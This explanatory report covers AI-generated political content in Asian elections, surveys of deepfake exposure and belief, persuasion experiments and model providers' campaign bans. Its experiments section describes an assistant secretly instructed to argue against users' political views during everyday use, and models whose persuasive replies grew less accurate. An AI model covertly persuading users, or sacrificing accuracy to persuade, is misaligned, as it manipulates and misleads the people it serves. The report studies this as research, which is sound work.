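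The Quint found at least 19 widely circulated AI videos about four Indian state elections between January and April 2026, many without adequate disclosure. Several appeared on official party accounts. These videos do not show that parties had turned to deception, since an unlabelled cartoon can still be obviously artificial. But India had made clear labels compulsory in February, and official accounts are easy to identify. This suggests that the law deters parties much less than it deters the freelancers who work for them.

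## Surveys and election results: who saw it, who believed it, who won

People who make AI content for campaigns can explain what they want it to do, but they rarely know how many voters saw or believed it. In Indonesia, the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, worked with the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia to ask voters directly. They interviewed the same people before and near the end of the 2024 presidential campaign, and played them two deepfakes in the second interview.

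### Two clips and 1,919 voters

*Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) reports the results of a two-round survey of 2,020 eligible voters in 34 Indonesian provinces, 1,919 of whom took part in both rounds. The first round ran from 17 to 27 November 2023, just before the official campaign, and the second from 2 to 9 February 2024, ending five days before the vote. Interviewers met people face to face, which avoided excluding the roughly one-third of Indonesians who had no internet access in 2022, as an online survey would have done.

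One clip, which went viral in January 2024, carried a fake recording of Surya Paloh scolding Anies Baswedan. Paloh chairs NasDem, one of the parties that nominated Anies. Muhtadi and Wihardja think the clip's makers wanted Anies to look like Paloh's puppet. In the other clip, somebody had used AI to change the language of a speech Prabowo gave at the defence ministry from Indonesian to Arabic.

The interviewers played both clips to everyone, whether or not they had come across them before:

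| Answer, per cent of respondents | Paloh scolds Anies | Prabowo speaks Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen or heard it before | 23.2 | 18.6 |
| "Yes, it did happen" | 17.6 | 28.2 |
| "Doubtful" | 68.4 | 60.4 |
| Don't know or no answer | 14.0 | 11.4 |

Muhtadi and Wihardja call this exposure low, while Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats the same figures as a sign of how deepfakes could spread disinformation. Both readings are reasonable. If the sample is representative, about 48 million voters had come across the Paloh clip, but the researchers chose clips that had gone viral, so most other deepfakes from the campaign probably reached far fewer people.

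The belief figures do not show how many voters the clips fooled during the campaign, because most respondents were watching them for the first time. Muhtadi and Wihardja do not report how many people had both seen a clip before and believed it. If seeing and believing were unrelated, the overlap would be about 4 per cent of voters for the Paloh clip and 5 per cent for the Arabic speech. It may have been larger, since *Social media news use amplifies the illusory truth effects of viral deepfakes* (Ahmed, Bee and colleagues, 2025) found in surveys from eight countries that people who had already seen a deepfake were more likely to think it accurate than people who had not.

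Respondents also could not answer with a plain "no", so "doubtful" covers both people who were sure a clip was fake and people who half believed it. Because the Arabic clip used real footage, some of those who remembered it may have been thinking of the original speech. Still, most people doubted both clips, even though nearly half of Indonesian respondents were unaware of video-editing software, according to 360info.

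### Whether supporters believed what suited them

Muhtadi and Wihardja used odds ratios to measure whether people believed the clips that helped their own candidate and rejected the ones that hurt him. The odds of believing a clip are the number of people who believe it divided by the number who don't. If 20 of 100 people in one group believe it, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 10 of 100 in another group do, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. The odds ratio is 0.11 divided by 0.25, or 0.44. A ratio below 1 means the second group is less likely to believe the clip, and a ratio of 1 means both groups are equally likely to believe it.

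In the panel, each odds ratio compares people one point apart on a scale from 0 ("not going to vote for them") to 10 ("will certainly vote for them"), after adjusting for age, gender, income, education and religion. The ratios are all between 0.8 and 1.2, so the difference per point is small, but it multiplies across the scale. If the ratio were 0.95 and 20 per cent of people at 0 believed a clip, ten steps would multiply the odds by about 0.6, and 13 per cent of people at 10 would believe it.

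The clearest result was that people who had stated a stronger preference for Anies in November were less likely to believe that Paloh had scolded him. People who had leaned towards Ganjar Pranowo were less likely to have seen the Arabic speech. Muhtadi and Wihardja suggest that Ganjar's more pluralist supporters get their information from different circles than the Muslim voters the clip was aimed at.

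The other results were weak. People who favoured Anies or Ganjar seemed less likely to believe the Arabic speech, but only at the 85 per cent confidence level instead of the usual 95, and the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for who used TikTok for election news. Prabowo's supporters were no more likely than others to believe the clip that flattered him. Candidate preference did not clearly predict who had come across the Paloh clip.

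There were twelve comparisons (two clips, three candidates, and separate questions about seeing and believing), and only two were statistically significant by the usual test. Across two surveys like this, chance alone would usually produce at least one such result, so the finding about Ganjar's supporters could easily be a coincidence. Schooling was more consistently linked to belief. People who had finished upper secondary school or university were less likely to believe either clip than people who had not finished primary school. Internet users were more likely to have seen the clips but no more likely to believe them.

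The researchers asked people about their preferences in November, so believing the Paloh clip, which dates from January, cannot have changed those answers. If they had asked everything in February and found that Anies's supporters rejected the clip, they could not have told whether supporting Anies made people doubt the clip or believing the clip put people off Anies.

This reasoning works less well for the Arabic speech. Indonesia's communications ministry labelled that video a hoax on 9 November, eight days before the first interviews, so some people may have seen it before they stated a preference. Muhtadi and Wihardja say their design rules out reverse causation, but it fully does so only for the Paloh clip.

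They then repeated the analysis with the preferences people stated in February, and the results became stronger. People inclined towards Prabowo were now more likely to have seen both clips and more likely to believe he had spoken Arabic, while people inclined towards Anies were less likely to believe either clip. The researchers treat this as extra support for their argument, but the survey cannot distinguish their explanation from two others. The Arabic clip may have won Prabowo some votes, which fits the results at least as well. Or February preferences may only be a better guide to what people thought in February, since almost a third of the panel had changed their choice by then.

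### Claims made without AI

Panel members also answered questions about seven rumours and accusations that did not depend on AI. Some were false, such as the story that Indonesia's Communist Party had been preparing Ganjar for the presidency. Others were partisan attacks that might be true. The best known was that nepotism had influenced the Constitutional Court ruling that allowed Gibran, Prabowo's running mate and the chief justice's nephew, to stand. Of those surveyed, 48 per cent had heard this claim and 31 per cent believed it.

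Belief followed political preference for all seven claims, much more consistently than for the deepfakes. Muhtadi and Wihardja suggest that the deepfakes were still too crude to divide people as sharply, but the subject matter may be a better explanation. Whether a court had bent the rules for the president's son was central to the election, unlike a speech in Arabic. Partisan belief was also well established before these tools existed. *Selective Belief* (Neyazi and Muhtadi, 2021) studied it in a survey of 1,820 people about Indonesia's 2019 elections.

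Fulcrum's *Indonesia’s 2024 Presidential Campaigns* reports that, in the first round of interviews, fewer than 10 per cent of people believed any of the false rumours they were asked about, while 17.6 per cent believed one deepfake clip and 28.2 per cent believed the other. But the interviewers played the clips and only described the rumours, and they had warned people that some of the rumours were false. Either difference could explain the gap, so the figures don't establish that the deepfakes were more convincing than ordinary rumours.

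A fuller report on the panel, ISEAS's *Disinformation and Election Propaganda* (2025), looked at whether such claims changed votes. Among swing voters, hearing more of them made no difference, but coming to believe prominent ones was associated with changing their vote. The study describes the change in belief as the cause, but the change of vote may often have come first, because voters who have just decided to abandon a candidate have a new reason to believe bad things about him.

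### Did the cuddly image win it for Prabowo?

Prabowo's *gemoy* image reached far more people than either deepfake. Tapsell cites surveys taken a month before the vote in which 60 per cent of Indonesians had heard of the gemoy campaign. More than 70 per cent of those liked it, or at least 42 per cent of all Indonesians. These figures cover the whole campaign, including the dancing, not just the AI cartoon.

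The same surveys found that support for Prabowo rose with TikTok use. Over 57 per cent of weekly users and 61.6 per cent of daily users said they were likely to vote for him, compared with 48 per cent of television viewers and 40 per cent of daily X users. This does not show that TikTok persuaded anyone, because its users are younger than average and young people favoured Prabowo. His supporters may also have spent more time on an app full of videos they enjoyed.

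*Assessing Prabowo-Gibran's Victory* (Muhtadi and Muslim, 2024) draws on an exit poll of 2,975 voters, and its main evidence is the voters' age. Muhtadi and Muslim rank President Joko Widodo's popularity as the most important reason for Prabowo's win, but they also credit the gemoy image with attracting young voters. A 2026 interview study by Prawira and colleagues cites the same pollster's figure that 71 per cent of Generation Z voters chose Prabowo.

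Prabowo's lead among the youngest voters seems to have existed largely before the official campaign. Lau and Wihardja (2024), in *Indonesia’s 2024 Presidential Election*, studied the 602 panel respondents who changed their choice between November and February. Among these swing voters, Generation Z leaned more towards Anies than older people did, and millennials were more likely than Generation Z to choose Prabowo. Gemoy could still have helped create Prabowo's early lead, because some of the AI material was already circulating in November.

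The interviews by Prawira and colleagues do not settle the matter. They mention 15 informants in the text but list 18 in a table. Five of those listed supported Prabowo, and only one of the five was under 25. The study quotes none of them on how the cartoon affected their opinion of him. Prawira and colleagues warn against reading their account of his softened image as a firm causal claim, but elsewhere conclude that the strategy "successfully diminished negative perceptions" of his past. They also cite a December 2023 survey in which only 38 per cent of the public knew about the human rights cases, so many voters had no bad impression for the cartoon to change.

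Other evidence for gemoy is mostly about popularity. Fulcrum's *How TikTok's Visual Politics Shaped Indonesia's 2024 Election* reports that people used the campaign's AI selfie app 2.5 million times within six weeks. Even if each use came from a different voter, that would be just over 1 per cent of the electorate. In *Lessons from Indonesia's 2024 election*, the activist Afifah Fitriyani told Rezwan that many people, including some of her friends, had chosen candidates for their online image rather than their record. This was probably common, but she could not say how often it happened.

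The explanation based on Widodo has stronger support. Ganjar led the polls in mid-2022, when voters saw him as the president's natural successor. After Widodo's son joined Prabowo's ticket, Ganjar's support collapsed, while the president's approval rating stayed above 75 per cent. Part of this shift appeared in the panel of 1,919 respondents, where Prabowo gained a net 173 supporters between November and February. A net 101 of them came from Ganjar and only three from Anies, because 95 people left Anies for Prabowo and 92 went the other way. If a likeable image had been the main attraction, it should have won over more of Anies's supporters too, but the gains came mostly from Ganjar's supporters, who had the most reason to follow Widodo.

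Swing voters' opinions of the candidates are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Their ratings of Prabowo and Gibran's personalities rose in 32 per cent of cases and fell in 22 per cent. Ratings of the pair's policies rose more often, in 40 per cent of cases, and fell in 21 per cent. Lau and Wihardja mention the promise of free school meals, which is easy to understand and useful to poor families. But people who switch to a candidate often start to approve of everything about him, so the ratings may be a result of the switch.

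The two explanations also overlap. Tapsell argues that Widodo's backing gave Prabowo access to an existing network of influencers and paid online supporters, who then spread the gemoy material. The cartoon may in turn have made Prabowo, a former special forces commander, easier for Widodo's voters to accept. Prabowo won 58.6 per cent of the vote, more than twice Anies's 24.9. The cartoon probably helped, but no survey shows that any particular share of that margin was due to AI.

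### AI use and results in the other countries

The BJP was probably the largest user of AI in India's 2024 general election, and it did worse than it had expected. It won 240 seats, down from 303 in 2019 and below its target of 370, and needed allies to stay in power. In Uttar Pradesh, where most of the partisan AI images in the WhatsApp study favoured the party, it fell from 62 seats to 33.

The results in Tamil Nadu are also hard to interpret. The BJP used AI to dub Modi's speeches into Tamil and won no seats there, yet its share of the state's vote roughly tripled, partly because it stood in many more constituencies than in 2019. The DMK and the AIADMK both used AI to recreate the voices of dead leaders, but the DMK's alliance won all 39 seats and the AIADMK won none.

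In Pakistan, the candidates backed by Imran Khan's party won the most seats after the party campaigned using a clone of his voice. Anger at his imprisonment could explain this result without AI. Other people had used deepfakes to tell his supporters to boycott the vote. Turnout fell from about 52 per cent in 2018 to 47 per cent, but the shutdown of mobile service on polling day is a more plausible cause. The drop amounts to more than six million voters, while the three best-documented boycott clips had about 445,000 views on X. Khan's party also disputed the count, so the official result is an uncertain measure of how people voted.

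The figures for Bangladesh in 2026 are more detailed. The Daily Star identified 220 disinformation posts, and Dawn breaks them down by the party each account seemed to support. The vote shares below come from the Election Commission, as reported in The Financial Express' *BNP gets 49.97pc, Jamaat 31.76pc* (2026).

| Accounts' apparent side | Share of watchlist | Disinformation posts | AI-generated posts | Share of engagement | Party's share of vote |
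|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaat-e-Islami | 25.6% | 96 | 27 | 90.7% | 31.8% |
| BNP | 14.5% | 38 | 17 | 3.6% | 50.0% |
| Awami League | 27.4% | 78 | 14 | 5.1% | Banned |

Of the 220 posts, 58 (26 per cent) were AI-generated, more than the 17 per cent suggested by Bubun and Ayon's count of AI disinformation from the same watchlist.

Pro-Jamaat accounts posted more than pro-BNP accounts and received more engagement. They led in posts partly because the newspaper monitored far more of them, but they also posted at a higher rate, with about six posts for every ten accounts compared with about four for every ten pro-BNP accounts. The gap in engagement is much too large to be explained by the number of accounts monitored. Nearly four in five pro-Jamaat posts attacked the BNP.

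The BNP won a landslide anyway, but Jamaat took 68 seats, according to Michigan Public (2026), and had never before won more than 18. People can therefore cite the result as evidence that AI disinformation is useless or as a reason to fear it.

Both results have good explanations that have nothing to do with AI. Chatham House's *Bangladesh election reveals a transformed political landscape* (2026) reports opinion polls in which nearly 48 per cent of Awami League voters were moving to the BNP after the government banned their party. Jamaat attracted younger and better-educated voters who saw it as disciplined and honest. The ban also left Jamaat as the BNP's only large rival, because the Awami League and the BNP had long dominated Bangladeshi politics.

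If AI videos had moved 2 per cent of all voters from the BNP to Jamaat, a large effect for any campaign tool, they would not have changed the winner. Without them, the BNP would have won by about 52 per cent to 30 instead of 50 to 32. In a constituency like Beauty Begum's, which she lost by fewer than 3,000 votes in 2024, a much smaller effect could have changed the result. Effects can also cancel out when rival parties use the same tools, as they did in Tamil Nadu.

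Growing support for a party can also increase the amount of AI content about it, because the party has more enthusiasts to make videos and more people willing to share them. Its share of posts and its share of votes would then rise together even if the videos persuaded nobody. A better test would compare similar constituencies with different exposure to AI content, but nobody seems to have published exposure figures for individual constituencies. Experimenters avoid the problem by choosing at random who sees a clip, although they usually have to measure opinions rather than election votes.

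## Controlled experiments: can AI change political opinions?

Surveys cannot show whether seeing a deepfake makes people believe it. In the eight-country survey by Ahmed and colleagues, people who had seen a deepfake before believed it more. Repetition may have made it convincing, or credulous people may spend more time where deepfakes circulate. The partisan pattern of belief that ISEAS (2024) reported in Indonesia is open to similar doubts about cause and effect.

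In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people at random either to see a clip or to join a control group that doesn't. With enough participants, the two groups will be much alike in age, party, gullibility and everything else. If their opinions then differ by more than chance would produce, the clip caused the difference. Researchers report the difference in percentage points or standard deviations (SD). A shift of 0.36 SD would move someone with the median opinion past about 14 per cent of other people, and a shift of 0.034 SD past about 1 per cent.

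### Experiments on voters in the region

Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of whether a dead leader's synthetic speech or a cloned-voice call changes opinions or votes in South or Southeast Asia. Existing experiments test related questions.

In 2025 Neyazi, Tan and Kuru published a survey experiment in which 1,627 people in India read different news stories about the growing use of deepfakes in the 2024 campaign. Reading that rival parties were using deepfakes did not polarise people's attitudes towards coalitions, parties or leaders. People who approved of candidates using AI were less polarised to begin with, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers could not assign approval at random. The experiment did not test the effect of watching a deepfake. In *Adjusting news accuracy perceptions after deepfakes exposure*, Ahmed, Wang and Bee showed Indian participants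 a deepfake, but they measured how accurate people then found news about the deepfake's subject, not what they thought of a politician.

The experiment most similar to India's cloned calls used no AI. In *Press 1 for Roads*, Golden, Gulzar and Sonnet (2025) worked with 40 provincial politicians in Pakistan and offered 20 of them the chance to script and record questions for citizens. Automated calls played the recordings to a representative sample of households, who could answer on their phones. Response rates were relatively high, so evidently Pakistani voters will stay on the line for a recorded politician. But the politicians did not use the answers to change their services or their contact with voters. The experiment tested whether politicians would listen to citizens, and it leaves open whether the calls won the politicians any support.

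### Forged scandals

Most experiments with political deepfakes come from North America and Europe, and they usually test an invented scandal. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* draws on two experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. In the first, researchers showed participants a fictitious scandal in a mock Facebook feed, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text or a sketch by an impersonator. Participants found the deepfake about as credible as the text or the audio. In the second, participants often mistook real videos of a politician in a scandal for deepfakes when the politician belonged to their own party. Politicians who call real footage fake to escape blame, a benefit known as the liar's dividend, need supporters to make this mistake.

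*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) measured how much fake videos harmed a politician, rather than whether viewers found them credible. Among 2,085 participants, videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal worsened attitudes towards an innocent politician and reduced intentions to vote for them, while text-only fakes did not. Cheapfakes did as much harm as deepfakes, which supports the Indian fact-checkers' view that AI added little to ordinary editing. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm.

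An Irish experiment gave less consistent results. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that 6 per cent of participants falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, compared with 14 per cent after an audio or video deepfake and 25 per cent after a better deepfake made with a paid service. The paid deepfake reduced participants' desire to vote for Simon Harris by 23 per cent, and an audio-only version, a cheaper medium, reduced it by 31 per cent. Deepfakes of another party leader, Mary Lou McDonald, had no effect on voting intentions. The story seems to have mattered at least as much as the technology.

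Voice clones were already hard to recognise in 2024. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, 2024) found that listeners mistook a clone for the person it copied about 80 per cent of the time. They identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Newer clones are probably even harder to recognise.

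### Conversations with chatbots

Early trials of AI-written political text found modest effects. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviews these trials and cites messages written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that raised Americans' support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2 to 4 per cent. None of the three studies that compared targeted with untargeted messages found a significant difference, roughly as the sceptics had predicted in 2023.

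*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political issues. A conversation with a model moved opinion about 40 to 50 per cent more than a 200-word message did. Models were most persuasive when their replies contained many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

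In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change opinions of candidates rather than issues. They randomly assigned voters to a chatbot arguing for one of the leading candidates in a national election. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 vote, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effect on opposing voters was around 10 points in Canada and Poland in 2025. The American effect may have been smaller because voters had firmer opinions about two very familiar candidates. If so, an Indian voter's view of Modi should be about as hard to shift, while their view of an obscure local candidate should be much easier to change.

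In 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. Across four experiments they recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, typed messages to a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The shifts relative to that group were:

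| Persuader | Shift in agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words a message and made it wait about as long as a debater takes to type, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It had been winning mainly because it supplied more information faster, writing 294 words a reply compared with the debaters' 54.

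People who change their opinions may not act on them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI, lasting seven minutes on average, raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and a fact-heavy approach was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. The researchers compared only 15 versions of the conversation in the first study and eight in the second, so they could easily have missed a moderate link between changing opinions and getting signatures.

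Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. This matters in India, where much of the AI outreach went to a party's own supporters. Such messages could raise turnout without changing anyone's mind, as Sandeep Shastri suspected of the dead-leader videos. But the effect on signatures may not carry over to turnout, because voting can take a morning and signing a petition at the end of a paid survey takes only a minute.

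### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments guaranteed that the conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT or Claude and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks they paid participants to get used to it by doing tasks such as planning trips. In August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

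One group kept the ordinary assistant. A second group got an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The third group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The researchers expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and exposure rose to 60 per cent by the end. The other 40 per cent never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had chosen it because it relates to work and money, and had paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

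Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers also measured support for a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were on a ballot. The covert arguments moved 1 per cent of people in the intended direction, and the open conversation moved 21 per cent. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The 0.034 result passes the usual test of significance because the researchers had predicted its direction and tested only for that. The 95 per cent interval for the 1-point shift includes zero, running from −1.6 to 3.7.

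Low exposure explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions increased the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people the instructions actually reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is still only a fifth of 0.36. The covert remarks were also much weaker, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats gave more opportunities for such remarks received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

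Timing probably contributed to the tenfold difference too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, while many people in the covert group had last heard about basic income weeks before, so the covert effect may have faded. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the final 24 hours, the average covert effect was 0.099 SD, about three times the overall figure. This suggests that fading explains part of the difference, but the researchers warn against treating the subgroup result as causal, since people's own behaviour decided who was in the subgroup.

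Participants in the covert group rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it. A company could make its assistant argue harder or more often, but more users would then notice the persuasion.

In this study, the researchers gave the assistant deliberately restrained instructions and did not train the model to persuade. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, so the 21-point shift is probably near the top of what one conversation can do. It should not be read as a forecast of how people would choose between parties.

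### Reach times effect

The effect of a message on an election depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how far it moves them:

shift in the whole electorate = share of voters reached × average shift among those reached

If a campaign got 5 per cent of an electorate of one million to have a conversation as persuasive as the open one about basic income, it would reach 50,000 people and gain 21 per cent of them. Those 10,500 supporters would be 1.05 per cent of the electorate. If they all came from the only rival, the margin between them would change by 2.1 percentage points, enough to decide a close race but not most others. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the effect lasts until polling day, everyone votes and the rival does nothing similar.

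The first term tends to be low for a chatbot because the user has to bring up politics. During the 2026 US midterm campaign, only about 0.7 per cent of conversations on the experimental platform concerned the elections. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures for one week that September, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude. People who do raise politics are likely to be the most engaged, who are among the hardest to persuade.

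Phone calls and videos can reach people who did not seek them out, because callers choose the numbers and platforms' recommendation systems promote popular clips. The 50 million Indian calls that Outlook India cites could have reached at most about 5 per cent of the electorate. Chen reported that the Suharto video had 4.7 million views on X, equal to about 2 per cent of the number of voters in Indonesia, though one person can account for several views and some viewers were abroad.

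Such formats reach more people partly because they leave out what made the conversations persuasive. A 30-second recording holds perhaps 75 words and cannot answer an objection. If it reached 5 per cent of the electorate and moved 1 per cent of those people, it would shift 0.05 per cent of the electorate, or one voter in 2,000. Even 1 per cent may be too high, since Velez and colleagues cite a review of 49 American field experiments that found minimal persuasive effects from campaign contact in general elections.

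Even a tiny effect could be worth the money. If half the people called listened and one listener in a hundred changed their vote, a campaign would need 200 calls for each vote gained. At half a rupee a call, that would cost 100 rupees, or a little over a dollar. If only one listener in 10,000 changed their vote, each vote would cost 10,000 rupees, and the party might do better to hire canvassers. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth, so the size of the market for these calls is not evidence that they persuade voters.

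### Dislike of AI outreach

Campaigns may also lose goodwill by using AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether it gave information or tried to persuade.

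On seven-point scales, people rated the AI version as less acceptable by 0.58 points in the US and 0.55 in the UK, or roughly 0.4 SD. They also rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower and were more inclined to avoid future contact, but they were no less willing to take part in the conversation. Outreach that openly aimed to persuade was also unpopular, whether a human or an AI did it. In Britain, adding AI lowered ratings less when the outreach was persuasive than when it was informative, perhaps because people already disliked the persuasive approach.

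The penalty may be smaller in India. The participants imagined a campaign whose position differed from their own, but many of the government benefit recipients a BJP volunteer calls will be supporters. Some Indian voters also thought the politician had phoned them personally, so they could not object to being called by a machine. The experiment measured only the annoyance a campaign risks by disclosing the AI, not the anger it risks if voters later find out that it hid the AI.

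### Whether labels undo the effect

People can remember labels well. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people, mostly young, short clips of President Biden labelled as real or as deepfakes. When participants were later asked where particular statements had come from, they were right about 93.8 per cent of the deepfakes and 84.2 per cent of the real clips.

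Remembering that a clip is fake does not mean ignoring it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a video in which a fictional local official, secretly filmed in a bar, admits taking a bribe. Some participants saw a version with an actor and others a face-swapped version. Beforehand they read no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific statement that this video was a deepfake. They then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty):

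| Warning | Average rating after the deepfake | Average rating after the real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A control group, for whom bar noise hid the confession, gave an average rating of −0.29. Compared with this group, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with the specific warning, so the warning removed a little over 60 per cent of the effect. Even participants who said they believed the warning often relied on the confession. These proportions are rough because the control group had only 48 people and the other groups 34 to 40 each. The official was fictional, and some participants may have treated the video as the only clue in a puzzle, regardless of the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

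In the right-hand column, a general reminder that deepfakes exist made people significantly less sure that a genuine confession was real. Public campaigns that only tell people to beware of deepfakes may therefore help politicians who want to deny real recordings, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

A larger experiment, with 1,250 UK participants, confirmed that specific warnings work only partly. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) used a video of an AI-generated witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Participants who saw the video rated the politician as more guilty than those who did not, even if they had been warned, though the warning reduced the effect. The researchers had expected British viewers to trust a witness with an Indian accent less, but they trusted her more, possibly because flaws in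 a synthetic voice are harder to hear in an unfamiliar accent. Indian listeners would presumably notice such flaws more easily in their own accent.

Labels seem to have even less effect on written arguments. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made a text about a policy seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on support for it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also found that labeled messages were no less persuasive. This makes sense, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. Labels matter more for confessions, as we would expect, since a confession is evidence only if the person really made it.

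### What carries over to a cloned call or a cartoon

The large effects of AI conversations do not carry over to one-way calls. The chatbots talked with people for several minutes, wrote hundreds of words and answered each person's objections. A synthetic Rathore reminding someone of a pension does none of this. The results would apply better to a cloned voice that can hold a conversation. Campaigns tried this in 2024 without much success, though newer voice agents make it more practical. But participants in the experiments typed their messages and were paid to continue, whereas a voter can hang up.

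The findings on voice recognition apply more directly to phone calls, since a listener on a phone line has less information to judge a voice by than one in an experiment. The petition results suggest that any effect of a call may appear in turnout among existing supporters, although no experiment has tested this with a cloned voice.

Prabowo's cartoon gave voters no argument or information to weigh, so the conversation studies have little bearing on it. The deepfake studies tested accusations rather than attempts to make a politician likeable, but they do weaken the common reassurance that a picture is harmless if everybody knows it is artificial. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes American and Dutch experiments in which deepfakes hurt politicians even when viewers realised they were fake. An obvious fake could plausibly improve a reputation too. That remains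 a guess, because liking a cartoon is different from believing a scandal, and voters saw the cartoon on billboards for months rather than once.

The AI-generated witness in the study by Spearing and colleagues is much more like Bangladesh's invented voters. She is a stranger accusing a politician, like the woman in the Uttorbongo Television video who says that BNP leaders took her money. A specific label on that video would probably have reduced the accusation's effect without eliminating it.

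Indian parties could test whether their own calls change votes or turnout. A campaign with a list of 300,000 numbers could leave out the voters at a randomly chosen tenth of polling stations and compare the results there with those at the other stations, since India publishes results for each station. This would cost less than calling everyone on the list.

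## Tests of the rules: model providers

A model provider can act before any voter sees a fake by refusing a request, marking the output as AI-generated, or closing the customer's account. By January 2024, Midjourney and OpenAI had both banned political campaigns from using their tools. Indonesia's election on 14 February was an early test of those bans, and the campaigns broke them more or less openly.

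### What the companies banned and what the campaigns did

Midjourney's terms barred users from making pictures for political campaigns or using the tool to sway an election. OpenAI updated its rules on 10 January, five weeks before the vote. It prohibited campaigning and lobbying, including material personalised for particular groups of voters, and it prohibited images of real people. The company's stated reason, quoted by Duffy (2024) in *AI in Context*, was that it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion.

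Reuters' *Generative AI faces major test as Indonesia goes to the polls* draws on interviews with 26 people, including political advisers, technology executives and artists. Nine senior campaign staffers said OpenAI's models powered many of the tools in use, and the coordinator of Prabowo's digital team said they powered his campaign's platform. Midjourney generated Prabowo's cartoon. Yose Rizal said his speech-writing app, Pemilu.AI, used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

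Midjourney did not answer Reuters' questions. OpenAI said it was investigating the tools Reuters had identified, but that an initial review had found "no evidence" of anyone using its products in the election. This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of nine staffers and the developer, Rizal, who named the models he used. Rizal may have exaggerated his sales, but he gained little by naming a supplier whose rules he seemed to be breaking.

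OpenAI did enforce its ban in the United States that January, when it cut off the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate in the Democratic presidential primary. Biddle points out in *When AI brings ‘ugly things’ to democracy* that OpenAI acted only after The Washington Post had reported on the bot. Journalists found the violations in both countries, but OpenAI does not seem to have announced any penalty in Indonesia.

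### Why the bans failed

Vague wording explains some of this. Duffy argues that Midjourney's rule expresses a value more than it sets an enforceable limit, and a fan who draws a candidate for fun might not know whether it applies. But a paid commission to draw Prabowo and his running mate was campaign work on any reading. OpenAI's wording gave Rizal more room to argue that Pemilu.AI complied. He told Reuters that it did not create political campaigns and only supported candidates' decisions, though the app writes slogans.

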